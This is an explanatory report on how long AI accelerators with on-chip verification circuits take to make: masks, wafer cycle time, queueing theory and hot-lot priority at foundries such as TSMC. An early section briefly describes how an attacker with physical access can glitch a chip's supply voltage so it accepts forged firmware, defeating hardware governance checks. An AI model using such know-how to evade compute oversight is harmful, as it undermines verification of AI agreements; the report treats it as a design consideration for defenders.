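# Hot lots, wafer cycle time and the shortest schedule for urgent AI chips

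## What happens between a finished chip design and a working accelerator

An AI accelerator is a packaged chip for training or running AI models. It consists of one or more pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, joined to stacks of fast memory. Nvidia, Google and a handful of other companies design accelerators, and contract manufacturers called foundries, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, make most of them. Suppose a government, or a group of states with an agreement about AI, has a finished design for accelerators with added circuits that show whether their owners are keeping to the agreement. What is the soonest it can have working accelerators?

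A chip goes through hundreds of manufacturing steps in a fixed order, and between steps it often waits in a queue for the next machine. A crash program, an urgent effort that uses money and priority freely to save time, can shorten the queues more easily than the steps themselves, so the time it saves depends on what happens at each stage, not only on the money spent.

### Why some verification features need new silicon

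Some of the features an agreement might require are already on the market. Nvidia's current GPUs (graphics processors, the most common kind of accelerator) offer attestation, which *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) defines as a signed measurement, produced by the hardware, of the software loaded at launch. The signature traces back to the manufacturer, so a remote party can check what a chip is running before trusting it. More ambitious proposals, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), combine a small extra processor that monitors the accelerator's work with an enclosure that protects both against tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes uses that include checking a chip's approximate location, limiting the total computation used to train a model, and encrypting a model's weights (the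 numbers that make up the trained model) before they leave the device.

Checking a chip's location might not require a new chip. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the answer comes back after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. James Petrie, a compute security researcher, told Transformer that according to Nvidia's own documentation, its processors already contain the necessary key. If so, location checks would need only a change to the firmware, the low-level code that a manufacturer can replace after sale. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called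 tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a US congressman who co-sponsors a bill to require tracking, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The case for new silicon begins with the fact that firmware is only as trustworthy as the hardware it runs on. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common attack. Many chips check the manufacturer's signature before they run any firmware, but an attacker with physical access can disturb the chip's supply voltage during the check, and a chip without protection will then accept forged code. Software on the host computer can produce good evidence of what ran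 on an accelerator, but it cannot stop the owner from running something else and leaving no evidence. The counters in existing chips don't help much against a determined cheat either. Nvidia's H100 already counts its arithmetic operations, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates this the weakest of three ways to meter computation, because firmware can access the counters and Nvidia built them for debugging.

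A cooperative cloud company under domestic law might need nothing stronger, but rival states probably would. For them, Petrie and Aarne think the most secure option is a guarantee processor on the accelerator's main chip, because an attacker can hardly get at the signals there and nobody can divert chips before the processor is added. The addition can be small. Ansari cites a design with 10,000 security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, which together come to less than 1% of the H100's 80 billion. But even a small addition changes the pattern of transistors in the silicon, which no update can do to an existing chip. Fitting a separate device to finished accelerators, for example in place of the network card, is quicker, but an attacker can disconnect it more easily. Putting the circuits on the chip itself means going through every stage of manufacture.

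### The stages of manufacture

The schedule starts at tape-out, when the designers release the finished design for mask-making. An accelerator made of several pieces of silicon has several designs to release, so its tape-out date can be ambiguous. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) dates the tape-out of Jalapeño, OpenAI's first accelerator, to November 2025 and specifies that this means the whole packaged assembly, not just the main piece of silicon. Anyone who compares the speed of two chip projects has to check which event each company counts from.

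A good deal of work comes before tape-out, when the clock starts. Engineers design the circuits, then simulate the design and prove properties of it to find mistakes. By one industry figure in the *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026), this checking may take up 80% of the design effort. Security review also belongs at this stage. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) warns that vulnerabilities that enter a chip before fabrication can stay hidden until it is in use. In a chip meant to catch cheating, a security flaw could be worse than slow arithmetic. The time all this takes depends partly on where the count starts. OpenAI (2026) puts Jalapeño's path from initial design to tape-out at nine months, while Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the hiring of the first team. Nobody has yet built a working version of on-chip metering of computation,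 and Ansari relays an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it. A state with only a concept for its verification circuits would have to add the time to develop them to its schedule for accelerators.

The first step is to make the photomasks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. A modern chip can have up to 100 patterned layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and each layer needs at least one mask. Samsung's *A short introduction to semiconductor fabrication* explains that mask makers use an electron beam to write the pattern onto very pure quartz. The masks for one design, called its mask set, work only for that design, so a program that adds even a tiny verification circuit has to pay for new masks for every layer the circuit affects.

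Wafer processing comes next, in a factory called a fab. A wafer is a thin disk of silicon, 30 centimeters across in modern fabs. imec's *How are microchips made?* describes the basic cycle. Deposition lays a thin film of material over the wafer. In lithography, a machine coats the film with a light-sensitive layer and projects the mask's pattern onto it. Etching then removes the film wherever the pattern has left it exposed, and at some layers the fab also implants impurities that change how the silicon conducts. The fab repeats the cycle, first to build the transistors and then the metal wiring above them. Each layer sits on the one below, so the fab has to build them in order, however much it spends.

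The lithography machine prints one small rectangle at a time, then shifts the wafer and prints the next. Each rectangle can become one die, which is a bare piece of silicon, or several smaller dies. AI companies tend to design dies that nearly fill the rectangle. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (2026) estimates the main die of Jalapeño at around 840 square millimeters, against a maximum of 858. A wafer has the area for 84 dies of that size but holds fewer because its edge is round.

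Wafers move through a fab in lots, usually of 25, and each lot rides in a closed container along rails under the ceiling, as Semiconductor Engineering describes. When a machine handles wafers one at a time, the first one out has to wait for the other 24 before the container can leave. A lot takes months to get through a leading-edge fab, and it spends most of that time waiting.

Wafer test follows the last layer. Fine probes touch the contacts of each die while it is still part of the wafer, and a tester runs signals through it to find out which dies work. Some fail because a single speck of dust can ruin a circuit, and a large die is more likely to be hit by one. Designers plan for such defects; Shan and colleagues report, for example, that Jalapeño's design allows the use of dies with some faulty cores or memory channels. After testing, a saw or laser cuts the wafer apart, and the usable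 dies go on to packaging.

For an ordinary chip, packaging means a protective case with electrical contacts. An accelerator's package must also let the logic die exchange enormous amounts of data with its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies right beside the logic die. Advanced packaging joins them all on a layer of very fine wiring, and the accelerator can't be completed if any working part is missing. TSMC's main version is called CoWoS. From pictures released by OpenAI and Broadcom, Tom's Hardware identified one large compute die in the Jalapeño package, six HBM stacks, a smaller die that probably handles input and output, and two blank pieces of silicon that only provide structure.

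Final test repeats the electrical checks on the finished package. Assembly can damage parts that passed their tests on the wafer, and this is the first point at which the logic and memory can run together at full speed and heat. A failure here is expensive because one bad joint can mean scrapping several good memory stacks.

Then, in a step called bring-up, engineers get the first chips to run real software and check them against the design. Bring-up is meant to find mistakes in the design, which all the chips share, while final test looks for defects in individual chips. According to the NSF workshop's report, bring-up is hard because engineers can read or set any signal in a simulation but can't reach most of those signals in the real chip. OpenAI's engineers had only limited means of tracing activity in the first version of Jalapeño. By August 2026, when Shan and colleagues wrote, a second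 version with better tracing and about 25% more performance per watt was already in the fab. If bring-up exposes a serious fault, the chip needs a new version, called a respin, which requires new masks and another trip through all or part of the fab. If the chip has verification circuits, someone also has to try to defeat them on real hardware.

The last stage is volume production, which repeats everything from wafer processing to final test on a much larger scale. The masks already exist, but the fab may not have room. TSMC asks customers how many wafers they will need each quarter, allots capacity, and asks them to pay for it months before manufacturing starts, according to Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years*. In early 2026, most of the capacity on its newest process was already taken for the next two years. Customers can ask for a hot lot, which goes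 ahead of other lots in the queue at each machine, but Culpium adds that TSMC charges a large premium for these and does not guarantee them.

### Two finish lines

A program's schedule can be measured to either of two milestones. The earlier is the first working samples, a few accelerators that run software correctly on a lab bench. The later is enough accelerators to equip data centers. Samples are useful in a verification program because the parties to an agreement can inspect them, attack them and write software for them, but samples alone do not bring any data center under verification.

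Filling a large data center takes far more chips than sampling does. If a lot of 25 wafers carries at most 2,100 dies of Jalapeño's size, one lot is ample for samples. Shan and colleagues give the chip's power as 700 watts. Assuming, for illustration, that accelerators use half of a data center's power, a one-gigawatt site would hold about 700,000 of them. Making that many would take about 340 lots, even if every die worked.

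Jalapeño also shows how long it can take to get from working samples to volume production. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that samples were running in its lab at the intended speed and power, and it planned a first deployment by the end of the year. Two months later, Shan and colleagues expected production to rise gradually over 2027, with most of the output toward the end of that year. On those dates, the gap is more than a year. OpenAI was a commercial customer in a crowded market, not a state with emergency powers, so its schedule doesn't establish the shortest possible gap. Still, a report of working samples doesn't mean that the chips will soon arrive in quantity.

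### The critical path

Some stages can run at the same time. One fab can make the compute die while another makes the memory, and the two are combined only at packaging. The finishing date depends only on the critical path, which is the longest chain of steps that have to wait for each other.

An accelerator's total production time is the time its slowest part takes plus the time for packaging and test, which cannot start until every part is ready. In an invented example, the compute die takes 10 weeks, the input/output die 7, the memory 8, and packaging and test 3, so the total is 10 + 3 = 13 weeks. Paying the memory maker to halve its time to 4 weeks leaves the total at 13, because the finished memory has to wait for the compute die. Spending the money on the compute die instead, and cutting its time from 10 weeks to 6, shortens the total by only two weeks, to 11, because the memory, at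 8 weeks, is then the slowest part.

Real accelerators have branches like these. Jalapeño's compute die and input/output die are made on two different variants of TSMC's manufacturing process, and the memory probably comes from Samsung. Software is another branch. OpenAI's engineers have a simulator of the chip that Shan and colleagues report is accurate to within 5% of the measured hardware. Programmers can use such a simulator to do much of their work while the wafers are still in the fab, which adds no time to the schedule if they finish before the chips arrive.

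## Why a leading-edge wafer takes three to five months

Wafer processing usually takes longer than any other stage of making a chip. The engineering site EmbeddedRelated reports a manufacturing schedule from NXP, a Dutch maker of chips for cars and industry, in which wafer processing takes 14 of the 21 weeks. For the most advanced logic chips, the usual estimate for wafer processing alone is three to five months.

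A lot's cycle time is the time from its start in the fab to its finish, including waiting. The exact figures are trade secrets. Every fab has a proprietary target for each process, Mark LaPedus wrote in reply to a reader who questioned the estimates in his 2017 Semiconductor Engineering article on the subject. Outsiders have to estimate cycle times from public information, such as the number of layers in a process, the number of wafers in a fab, and occasional remarks by executives.

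### Layers and days per layer

A fab repeats similar steps for every mask layer, so the industry measures a fab's speed in days per mask layer, which is the cycle time divided by the number of layers. In 2017 Robert Leachman, a professor of industrial engineering at Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that fabs took 1 to 1.5 days per layer on average, and the best took 0.8. At those rates, a process with 80 layers would take 80 to 120 days on average and 64 days at the best fabs.

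Leachman's range may be a little optimistic. EmbeddedRelated collected other figures, including 1.5 days per layer from the chief technology officer of the foundry GlobalFoundries in 2017 and 1.5 to 2 days from a Qualcomm engineer in 2019. A 2010 survey of fabs that use 30-centimeter wafers found 2.5 days. At two days per layer, 80 layers would take more than five months. These figures come from different years and different kinds of fab, so they show the spread better than the average.

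The number of layers has grown with each generation of manufacturing process. Generation names such as "7nm" once referred to the size of a feature on the chip but are now only labels, with smaller numbers for newer processes. The table below multiplies the layer counts by Leachman's three rates. The first four rows use counts that Semiconductor Engineering gave in 2017, when 7nm and 5nm were still forecasts. The last row uses 81 masks, the count that TechRadar's *The future of leading-edge chips according to TSMC* and Patel and Ahmad's *Embracing Chaos* (2023) both give for TSMC's actual 5nm process, N5.

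| Process generation | Mask layers | Days in fab at 0.8 per layer | At 1 per layer | At 1.5 per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28nm | 40–50 | 32–40 | 40–50 | 60–75 |
| 14nm and 10nm | 60 | 48 | 60 | 90 |
| 7nm, forecast without EUV | 80–85 | 64–68 | 80–85 | 120–128 |
| 5nm, forecast without EUV | 100 | 80 | 100 | 150 |
| 5nm, as TSMC built it | 81 | 65 | 81 | 122 |

The 5nm process had fewer layers than forecast because it used extreme-ultraviolet lithography, or EUV. Older lithography machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers, which is too long to print the finest patterns in one exposure. Fabs got around this with multiple patterning, which splits one layer's pattern among two or more masks that are printed one after another. In the simplest version, the wafer goes through lithography and etching twice, which roughly doubles the time for that layer. A more elaborate version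 prints lines once, grows thin films on their sides to turn each line into two or four, and then uses more masks to cut the lines to length. David Fried of the software company Coventor told Semiconductor Engineering that one such sequence with three cuts could take 60 operations.

EUV light has a much shorter wavelength, so a single exposure can replace several. Michael Lercel of ASML, which makes the EUV machines, estimated in the same article that they would cut the cycle time at 7nm by at least a month. ASML had an interest in that estimate, but Lercel was probably right that EUV saves time, because the extra passes of multiple patterning delay every wafer, however many machines a fab has. A reader objected that an EUV machine then processed about 1,000 wafers a day, against 5,000 for an older one. That lower speed mainly limits how many wafers a fab can print, and a fab can buy more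 machines.

Newer processes have lost part of the saving because they use more EUV layers. TSMC's first 3nm process had about 25, almost double the number in N5, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Some needed double patterning again, although TSMC reduced their number in its second version, as Byrne explains in *N3E Will Be TSMC's Main 3nm Node*. Samsung's 3nm process has 20 EUV layers and its 2nm process will have a number in the high twenties, according to the market researcher TrendForce. These counts exclude the many layers that fabs still print with the older light, so an estimate of the total time needs the full layer count, which is up to 100 for a modern chip, according to ASML. At 1 to 1.5 days each, 100 layers take 100 to 150 days, or about three and a half to five months.

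### What the industry has disclosed

The few public statements about whole cycle times fit this reasonably well. EmbeddedRelated quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade group, as saying in February 2021 that the average was about 12 weeks and that advanced processes took 14 to 20 weeks (about 3.2 to 4.6 months). Assembly, packaging and test could add another six weeks.

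Later that year, SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5* put the cycle time for N5 at about three months, or 1.1 days for each of its 81 layers, and described the time for the 3nm process as "much higher". C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, had just told investors that 3nm production would begin in the second half of 2022 but would bring in revenue only in the first quarter of 2023, because the wafers took so long to make. His dates are too imprecise to calculate a cycle time in days, but it is unusual for the head of a foundry to attribute a delay that investors would notice to cycle time.

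In the most recent figure, from early 2026, Culpium reported that fabrication and packaging together took around four to six months at TSMC. If packaging and test take a month, fabrication takes three to five months. If they take the six weeks that the trade group allowed, fabrication takes two and a half to four and a half months. These figures support the estimate of three to five months, with some doubt about the lower end.

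The schedule of OpenAI's Jalapeño accelerator is a partial check on the three-to-five-month estimate. About seven months passed between its tape-out and the announcement of working samples. That included mask-making, packaging and the first tests, so the wafers can hardly have taken much more than five months, though OpenAI may have paid for priority.

Whether a chip takes closer to three months or five probably depends on the age of its process. Cycle times are longest when a process is new and drop as it matures, according to Semiconductor Engineering. TSMC's 2nm process, N2, is still new. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026) describes the company's plan to start mass production in five fab buildings within the first year. A verification chip on N2 would more likely take five months than three, and one on the mature 5nm process might take three or slightly less.

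### Counting the wafers in the fab

There is also a way to find the cycle time without knowing anything about layers or machines. Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, relates the number of things in a system to the time each one spends there:

cycle time = work in process / output rate

Work in process is the number of unfinished wafers or lots in the fab. If a fab has 12,000 lots in process and finishes 4,000 a month, the average lot spends three months in the fab. Processing the lots in a different order does not change this average.

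Patel and Ahmad report that a "gigafab", TSMC's term for its largest plants, has about 250,000 wafers in process at any time and finishes about 100,000 each month. The average wafer therefore takes two and a half months, or 76 days, which would be 0.94 days per layer for a 5nm design with 81 masks. These estimates are rough because the figures are round and a gigafab may run several processes at once. The 76-day estimate is close to SemiAnalysis's three months for N5, but Patel and Ahmad also wrote for SemiAnalysis, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be between unrelated sources.

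The law applies only while a fab starts and finishes wafers at about the same rate. A new fab that is building up production starts more wafers than it finishes, so dividing the number of wafers inside by the current output overstates the cycle time.

TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) relays a report that TSMC could reach 180,000 3nm wafers a month by early in the fourth quarter of 2026. If each took four months, a steady flow at that rate would mean 720,000 unfinished wafers, or nearly 29,000 lots. To bring the average down to three months at the same output, TSMC would have to reduce that total by 180,000, for example by starting no new wafers for a month while it finished old ones. Keeping output the same afterward would be difficult because shorter queues would leave some machines idle.

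TSMC doesn't publish its work in process, but it does publish its "inventory days", which are the value of its inventory divided by the cost of the goods it sells per day. This is close to Little's law with money in place of wafers. The figure was 87 days in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), but that doesn't mean a wafer takes 87 days.

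TSMC's days of inventory are a poor measure of how long a leading-edge wafer takes to make. The figure includes raw materials and finished goods as well as unfinished wafers, and it averages over old and new processes. It also counts an unfinished wafer only at its cost so far. If costs build up evenly, the average wafer in the fab has accumulated half its final cost, so a 120-day process contributes only about 60 days of inventory.

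Inventory days also change for reasons that have little to do with speed. They had risen by seven that quarter, mainly because N2 wafers were filling the fabs while N2 still brought in only 3% of wafer revenue. The next quarter they fell to 82, which TSMC attributed to higher wafer shipments, according to the Chinese transcript in 张's *台积电法说会*. Neither change is evidence that any lot moved faster or slower. Inventory days of 80 to 90 are compatible with a cycle time of three to five months, but also with many other cycle times.

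### Why lots spend so long in queues

In a fab, a lot goes to a lithography machine, then to an etcher and other tools, then back to lithography for the next layer, dozens of times. A fab therefore can't run like a bottling plant, where each bottle passes each machine once and all the machines run at the same pace. Semiconductor Engineering cites a Berkeley model of a fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month with 50 lithography machines, 40 etchers and 30 machines for one common type of deposition. In a process with 80 layers, every lot has to visit those lithography machines at least 80 times.

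Lots at layer 5 and lots at layer 60 wait for the same machine because the machines are too expensive to dedicate to single layers. An EUV machine cost about $150 million in 2021, according to SemiAnalysis. A fab that gave every layer its own machines would have to buy far more of them, and many would stand idle most of the time.

Work flows through a fab very unevenly. A furnace may process several lots together and release them at once to the next machine. Some ion implanters (the machines that add impurities) need a new set-up depending on which lot came before. A lot that fails a measurement may have to repeat a step. The machines also need constant attention. In jms_embedded's thread *Durations of process steps?* on SemiWiki, a chip-industry forum, one contributor wrote that fab tools don't so much break as "simply sneeze a little", after which somebody has to intervene.

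Uneven flow causes queues even when a machine has enough capacity on average. If a machine takes exactly an hour for each lot and a lot arrives every 65 minutes, no lot waits. If the same number of lots arrive in clumps, the machine is sometimes idle and sometimes has a queue, because it can't use the idle time to process lots that haven't arrived. The busier the machine is, the less spare time it has to clear a queue before the next clump arrives.

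A standard approximation for a single machine puts this into numbers:

X = 1 + [U/(1−U)]V

X is the X-factor, the total time a lot spends at the machine divided by the time it would spend there without waiting. U is utilization, the share of time the machine is busy. V is variability, the average of two measures of irregularity, one for the gaps between arrivals and one for the processing times. Each measure is the variance divided by the square of the mean. V is 0 if arrivals and processing times are perfectly regular, in which case no lot waits, and 1 if both are completely random (exponentially distributed).

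With V = 1, the results are:

- at 70% utilization, X = 1 + 0.70/0.30 = 3.3
- at 85% utilization, X = 1 + 0.85/0.15 = 6.7
- at 95% utilization, X = 1 + 0.95/0.05 = 20

Raising utilization from 70% to 95% gets about a third more output from the same machine, but each lot takes six times as long to get through it. Reducing variability cuts waiting time in proportion. At 95% utilization with V = 0.5, X is 10.5.

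Whole fabs do better than the single-machine formula suggests because they have groups of similar machines, and a lot can often go to whichever is free. With ten identical machines, one shared queue and the same randomness, queueing theory gives an X of about 2.7 at 95% utilization and above 10 at 99%. Less expensive machines can also have more spare capacity than the lithography machines. But a lot can't always use every machine in a group. Patel and Ahmad report that fabs try out an EUV mask on several machines and may then use it only on the one that gives the best results. When they do, lots at that layer queue for a single machine.

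The formula also explains why an expensive fab tends to be a slow one. The contributor to jms_embedded's thread who wrote of sneezing tools says the first rule in running a fab is to keep the lithography machines supplied with work at all times, because that is where the money is. A queue in front of each machine ensures this. TSMC benefits from full fabs, and told investors that higher utilization was one of the two main reasons its gross margin rose to 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026. Most of its customers order many months ahead, so an extra week in a queue matters little to them. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC uses advanced scheduling software to decide where lots go, with the stated aim of using equipment efficiently, which isn't the same as getting lots out quickly.

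Demand for AI chips has kept the newest fabs very full. Counterpoint Research estimated that TSMC's 3nm process reached 100% utilization within five quarters of mass production, according to The Asia Business Daily's *TSMC 3-Nanometer Process Achieves Full Utilization Within Five Quarters of Mass Production*. This presumably means that output matched the planned capacity, and plans leave some room for breakdowns. If every machine had been busy every minute, the queues would have grown without limit.

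The industry newsletter Global Semi Research reports that TSMC's Fab 15B, which makes chips on somewhat older processes, ran at around 70% of capacity for a long time, then filled up from late 2025. Its lots should now take considerably longer than they did, though TSMC, like other chipmakers, keeps its cycle times secret.

A government that controlled a fab could therefore speed up every lot in it by starting fewer wafers, without buying any machines. Lercel told Semiconductor Engineering that a fab at very low utilization can run at raw process time, which is the cycle time of a lot that never waits. Starting fewer wafers reduces output, so this would suit a program that wants samples much better than one that wants hundreds of thousands of accelerators. A program that needs only a few wafers can instead keep the fab full and run its wafers as hot lots.

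### How much of the time is processing

No kind of priority can shorten a wafer's cycle time below its raw process time, so raw process time matters more to a crash program than the ordinary cycle time does. Foundries keep it secret too. The simplest way to estimate it is to divide the cycle time by an X-factor for the whole fab, which is mostly between 3 and 5 in published sources. A 120-day cycle would then include 24 to 40 days of processing and 80 to 96 days of waiting.

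The X-factor is uncertain. A contributor to jms_embedded's thread who had studied the economics of cycle time with SEMATECH, an industry research consortium, put the average at 2.5 to 3.5. With an X-factor of 2.5, the raw process time would be 48 days.

Working in hours per layer gives a wider range. In another SemiWiki thread, *Primary contributors to wafer fab cycle time (which process steps?)*, jms_embedded started from 1 to 2 days per layer and X-factors of 3 to 5, and calculated roughly 5 to 16 hours of processing per layer. For 80 layers, that is 17 to 53 days. This estimate also divides cycle time by the X-factor, but with looser inputs, so it can't confirm the first.

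Adding up the steps is a better test. Leachman told Semiconductor Engineering that a lithography machine may take only one minute per wafer, but 45 minutes may pass before the lot can leave because all 25 wafers have to go through. An advanced process has 600 to 1,000 or more steps, according to the same article. If every step took 45 minutes, 600 steps would take about 19 days and 1,000 would take about 31.

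That is close to 24 to 40 days, but the assumption of 45 minutes per step is crude. Exposure and many etches take minutes, while some furnace steps take hours. Sources also differ on what counts as a step. The Semiconductor Industry Association gives a figure of up to 1,400 steps, which would take 44 days at 45 minutes each. Tom's Hardware gives about 5,000, which would take 156 days, longer than most estimates of the entire cycle with waiting included. The larger count must include many short operations that happen during a single visit to a machine.

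Some people in the industry think the true figure is far lower. A contributor to jms_embedded's second thread argued that wafers spend less than 5% of their time being processed, which would be under six days of a 120-day cycle. Much of this disagreement seems to be about whether to count processing time per wafer or per lot. In Leachman's example, each wafer is exposed for one minute and the lot takes 45 minutes. Each wafer spends most of that time waiting, but all 45 minutes count as processing for the lot because the machine is always working on one of its wafers.

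Both estimates could therefore be roughly right. For an ordinary lot of 25 wafers, about 24 to 40 days is the more realistic minimum, because the wafers travel together and have to wait for each other even if no other lot is in the way. A much shorter time would require smaller lots, or machines that process wafers one at a time at every step. According to Tom's Hardware, Atsuyoshi Koike, who heads the Japanese foundry Rapidus, favors single-wafer processing throughout the fab for this reason and accepts that the machines will be used less efficiently.

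## How hot lots move faster, and how fast they can go

A hot lot skips much of the waiting that takes up most of an ordinary lot's time in the fab. It still goes through the same steps, usually on the same machines, or tools, as other lots. Very large fabs could set tools aside for hot lots but rarely do, according to the *Cycle Time Management Newsletter* (2018) from FabTime, which sells software for managing cycle time.

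FabTime has found hot lots in every fab it has visited. Fabs use them for late orders, development work and the first wafers of a new product, which often get the highest priority. A crash program's first lot would belong to this last group.

### One hot lot at one group of tools

Suppose a hot lot has just come out of an etcher and next needs a thin film of oxide. *Semiconductor Fabs II* describes a program called the manufacturing execution system, which keeps a record of every lot in the fab, including its past, current and future steps. The system looks up the lot's next step and the group of tools that can perform it.

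Dispatch software then ranks the lots waiting for that group. Fabs keep their own rules private, but researchers have published a detailed simulated fab, SMT2020, with typical rules. In the version described in *Semiconductor Fab Scheduling with Self-Supervised and Reinforcement Learning* (Tassel, Kovács and colleagues, 2023), lots that must start their next step within a time limit go first, and priority class comes next. Among lots of equal priority, the software prefers those that the tool can process without a change of set-up, and it breaks remaining ties by order of arrival or by due date. *Integrating Critical Queue Time Constraints into SMT2020 Simulation Models* (Kopp, Hassoun and colleagues, 2020) describes another version, which puts priority class above the time limits. Under either rule, the hot lot is at or near the top of the list.

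An overhead vehicle has to bring the lot's container to the tool. One fab worker in jms_embedded's thread *Durations of process steps?* described a hot lot as a normal container that cuts in line for vehicles and for the tools' loading ports. If a suitable tool is free, processing starts at once. If all suitable tools are busy, the hot lot gets the next one to finish, ahead of regular lots that may have waited for hours.

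That tool may have the wrong set-up. *A New High-Volume/Low-Mix Simulation Testbed for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hassoun, Kopp and colleagues, 2019) describes SMT2020, a model in which a hot lot can force a set-up change. The hot lot can also interrupt a "cascade", in which one lot's wafers enter a tool while the previous lot's are still inside. A new chip needs its own set-up at every lithography step because no other product uses its masks. Each mask change takes 5 to 20 minutes in the model, so 81 changes would take 7 to 27 hours in total, unless staff load each mask before the lot arrives.

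### Jumping the queue or reserving the tool

FabTime divides hot lots into two classes. A front-of-the-line lot goes ahead of everything in the queue, but it still waits for the job in progress to finish, and the fab never keeps a tool empty for it. For a hand-carry lot, the fab holds tools idle before it arrives so that it hardly waits, and often one person on each shift is responsible for moving it along. FabTime has collected many nicknames for these lots, including "ambulance lots", "rocket lots" and "CEO lots".

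A contributor to jms_embedded's thread, who had paid TSMC to expedite a 5nm chip, explained that staff must override the automatic schedule throughout the process to keep other lots out of the way. Nobody carries the wafers by hand in a modern fab.

The name of a priority level doesn't reliably indicate what a customer gets. That contributor mentioned at least two cheaper levels, "hot lot" and "super hot lot". *A Study on the Impact of Lot Priorities on Cycle Times* (Wartelle, Christ and colleagues, 2023) defines super hot lots as lots that don't queue, but in SMT2020 they only rank ahead of other hot lots. A program negotiating with a foundry should therefore ask whether the fab will hold tools for its wafers.

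To hold a tool for a hot lot, the fab must forecast when the lot will arrive. FabTime's software can reserve the lot's next tool when the lot starts on the one before. A method that Y. H. Chung and three colleagues published in 2016, which FabTime summarizes, lets the fab choose how many steps ahead to look. The further ahead the fab reserves tools, the less the hot lot waits and the longer expensive tools stand idle.

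Wartelle and colleagues also describe the alternative, which is to interrupt a job to free its tool. This is risky for many steps. Another contributor to jms_embedded's thread says that when an etcher fails with wafers inside, those wafers are scrap. Stopping the etcher deliberately would presumably ruin them too.

Hand-carry service works only for very few lots at a time. FabTime warns that hand-carried lots start to delay each other when there are more than one or two in the fab.

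### The gain at a single tool

Queueing theory can show how much time a lot saves by going to the front of the line. In a model with one tool, lots arrive at random and processing times follow an exponential distribution with average S. U is again the tool's utilization, and Uh is the part of it due to hot lots.

When a hot lot arrives, the tool is busy with probability U. Exponential processing times have the odd property that the time left on a job averages S, however long the job has already run. The average wait for the job in progress, W0, is therefore:

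W0 = U × S

The hot lot also waits for any hot lots that arrived earlier. If the average wait of a hot lot is Wh, Little's law gives the average number in line as their arrival rate times Wh. Each takes S to process, so together they add Uh × Wh:

Wh = W0 + Uh × Wh

Solving for Wh gives:

Wh = W0/(1 − Uh)

In an ordinary queue, a lot waits for every lot ahead of it, so U replaces Uh, which gives the earlier formula with V = 1.

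Suppose the tool is busy 85% of the time and one lot in ten is hot, so U = 0.85 and Uh = 0.085. A hot lot waits 0.85/0.915 = 0.93 processing times. In an ordinary queue it would wait 0.85/0.15 = 5.67 of them. Adding the processing time gives an X-factor of 1.9 with priority and 6.7 without.

| Utilization | X-factor in an ordinary queue | X-factor of a hot lot, if one lot in ten is hot |
|---|---|---|
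| 70% | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 85% | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 20 | 2.0 |

Priority saves the most time in a crowded fab, where a hot lot still waits for little more than one job. The waiting it avoids shifts to the regular lots.

Almost all of the hot lot's remaining wait is for the job in progress. Even with no other hot lots competing for the tool, it would wait 0.85 processing times on average, and a higher rank would not shorten that. Only reserving the tool removes this wait, which is why a hand-carry lot can be faster than a front-of-the-line lot.

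The single-tool formula was fairly accurate in a test based on real fab data. Wartelle and colleagues took two weeks of records, covering 17,504 lots, from a group of 20 machines at STMicroelectronics' fab in Crolles, France. They randomly labeled some lots as hot and simulated the result. When fewer than 10% of the lots were hot, the hot lots got through the group more than three times as fast as they would have without priorities. The formula, applied to each machine, predicted this speed-up with an average error of 8.5%.

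### Tool groups, batches and breakdowns

Like the formula, the Crolles simulation assigned each lot to a particular machine on arrival, so a hot lot couldn't switch to another machine that became free sooner, as real lots often can. With ten identical tools at 85% utilization and a single queue, the version of the formula for parallel tools gives a hot lot an average wait of 0.06 processing times, compared with 0.35 for a lot in an ordinary queue. The hot lot's wait is short because all ten tools are busy only about half the time, and when they are, one of them will soon finish.

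At some layers, however, a lot has to return to the lithography machine that printed an earlier layer, because the machines differ slightly and the patterns might not line up if it used another. SMT2020 has three groups of layers with this rule. At those layers, a hot lot again has to queue for a single machine.

Real fabs have more such restrictions than the model does. *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues, 2025) compared SMT2020 with data from a real fab of similar size. The real fab made more than ten times as many products, and many of its steps could run on only some of the tools in a group. Hot lots in a real foundry therefore probably wait somewhat longer than those in the simulation.

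At furnaces and other batch tools, regular lots may have to wait for enough others to fill a batch. Chung and Huang (2002), in *Cycle time estimation for wafer fab with engineering lots*, modeled a fab in which priority lots run alone. These lots don't wait for a batch to form, but they still have to wait for any batch already in the furnace. If a step takes six hours and the only suitable furnace is in use, a lot that arrives at a random moment waits three hours on average before its own six-hour run.

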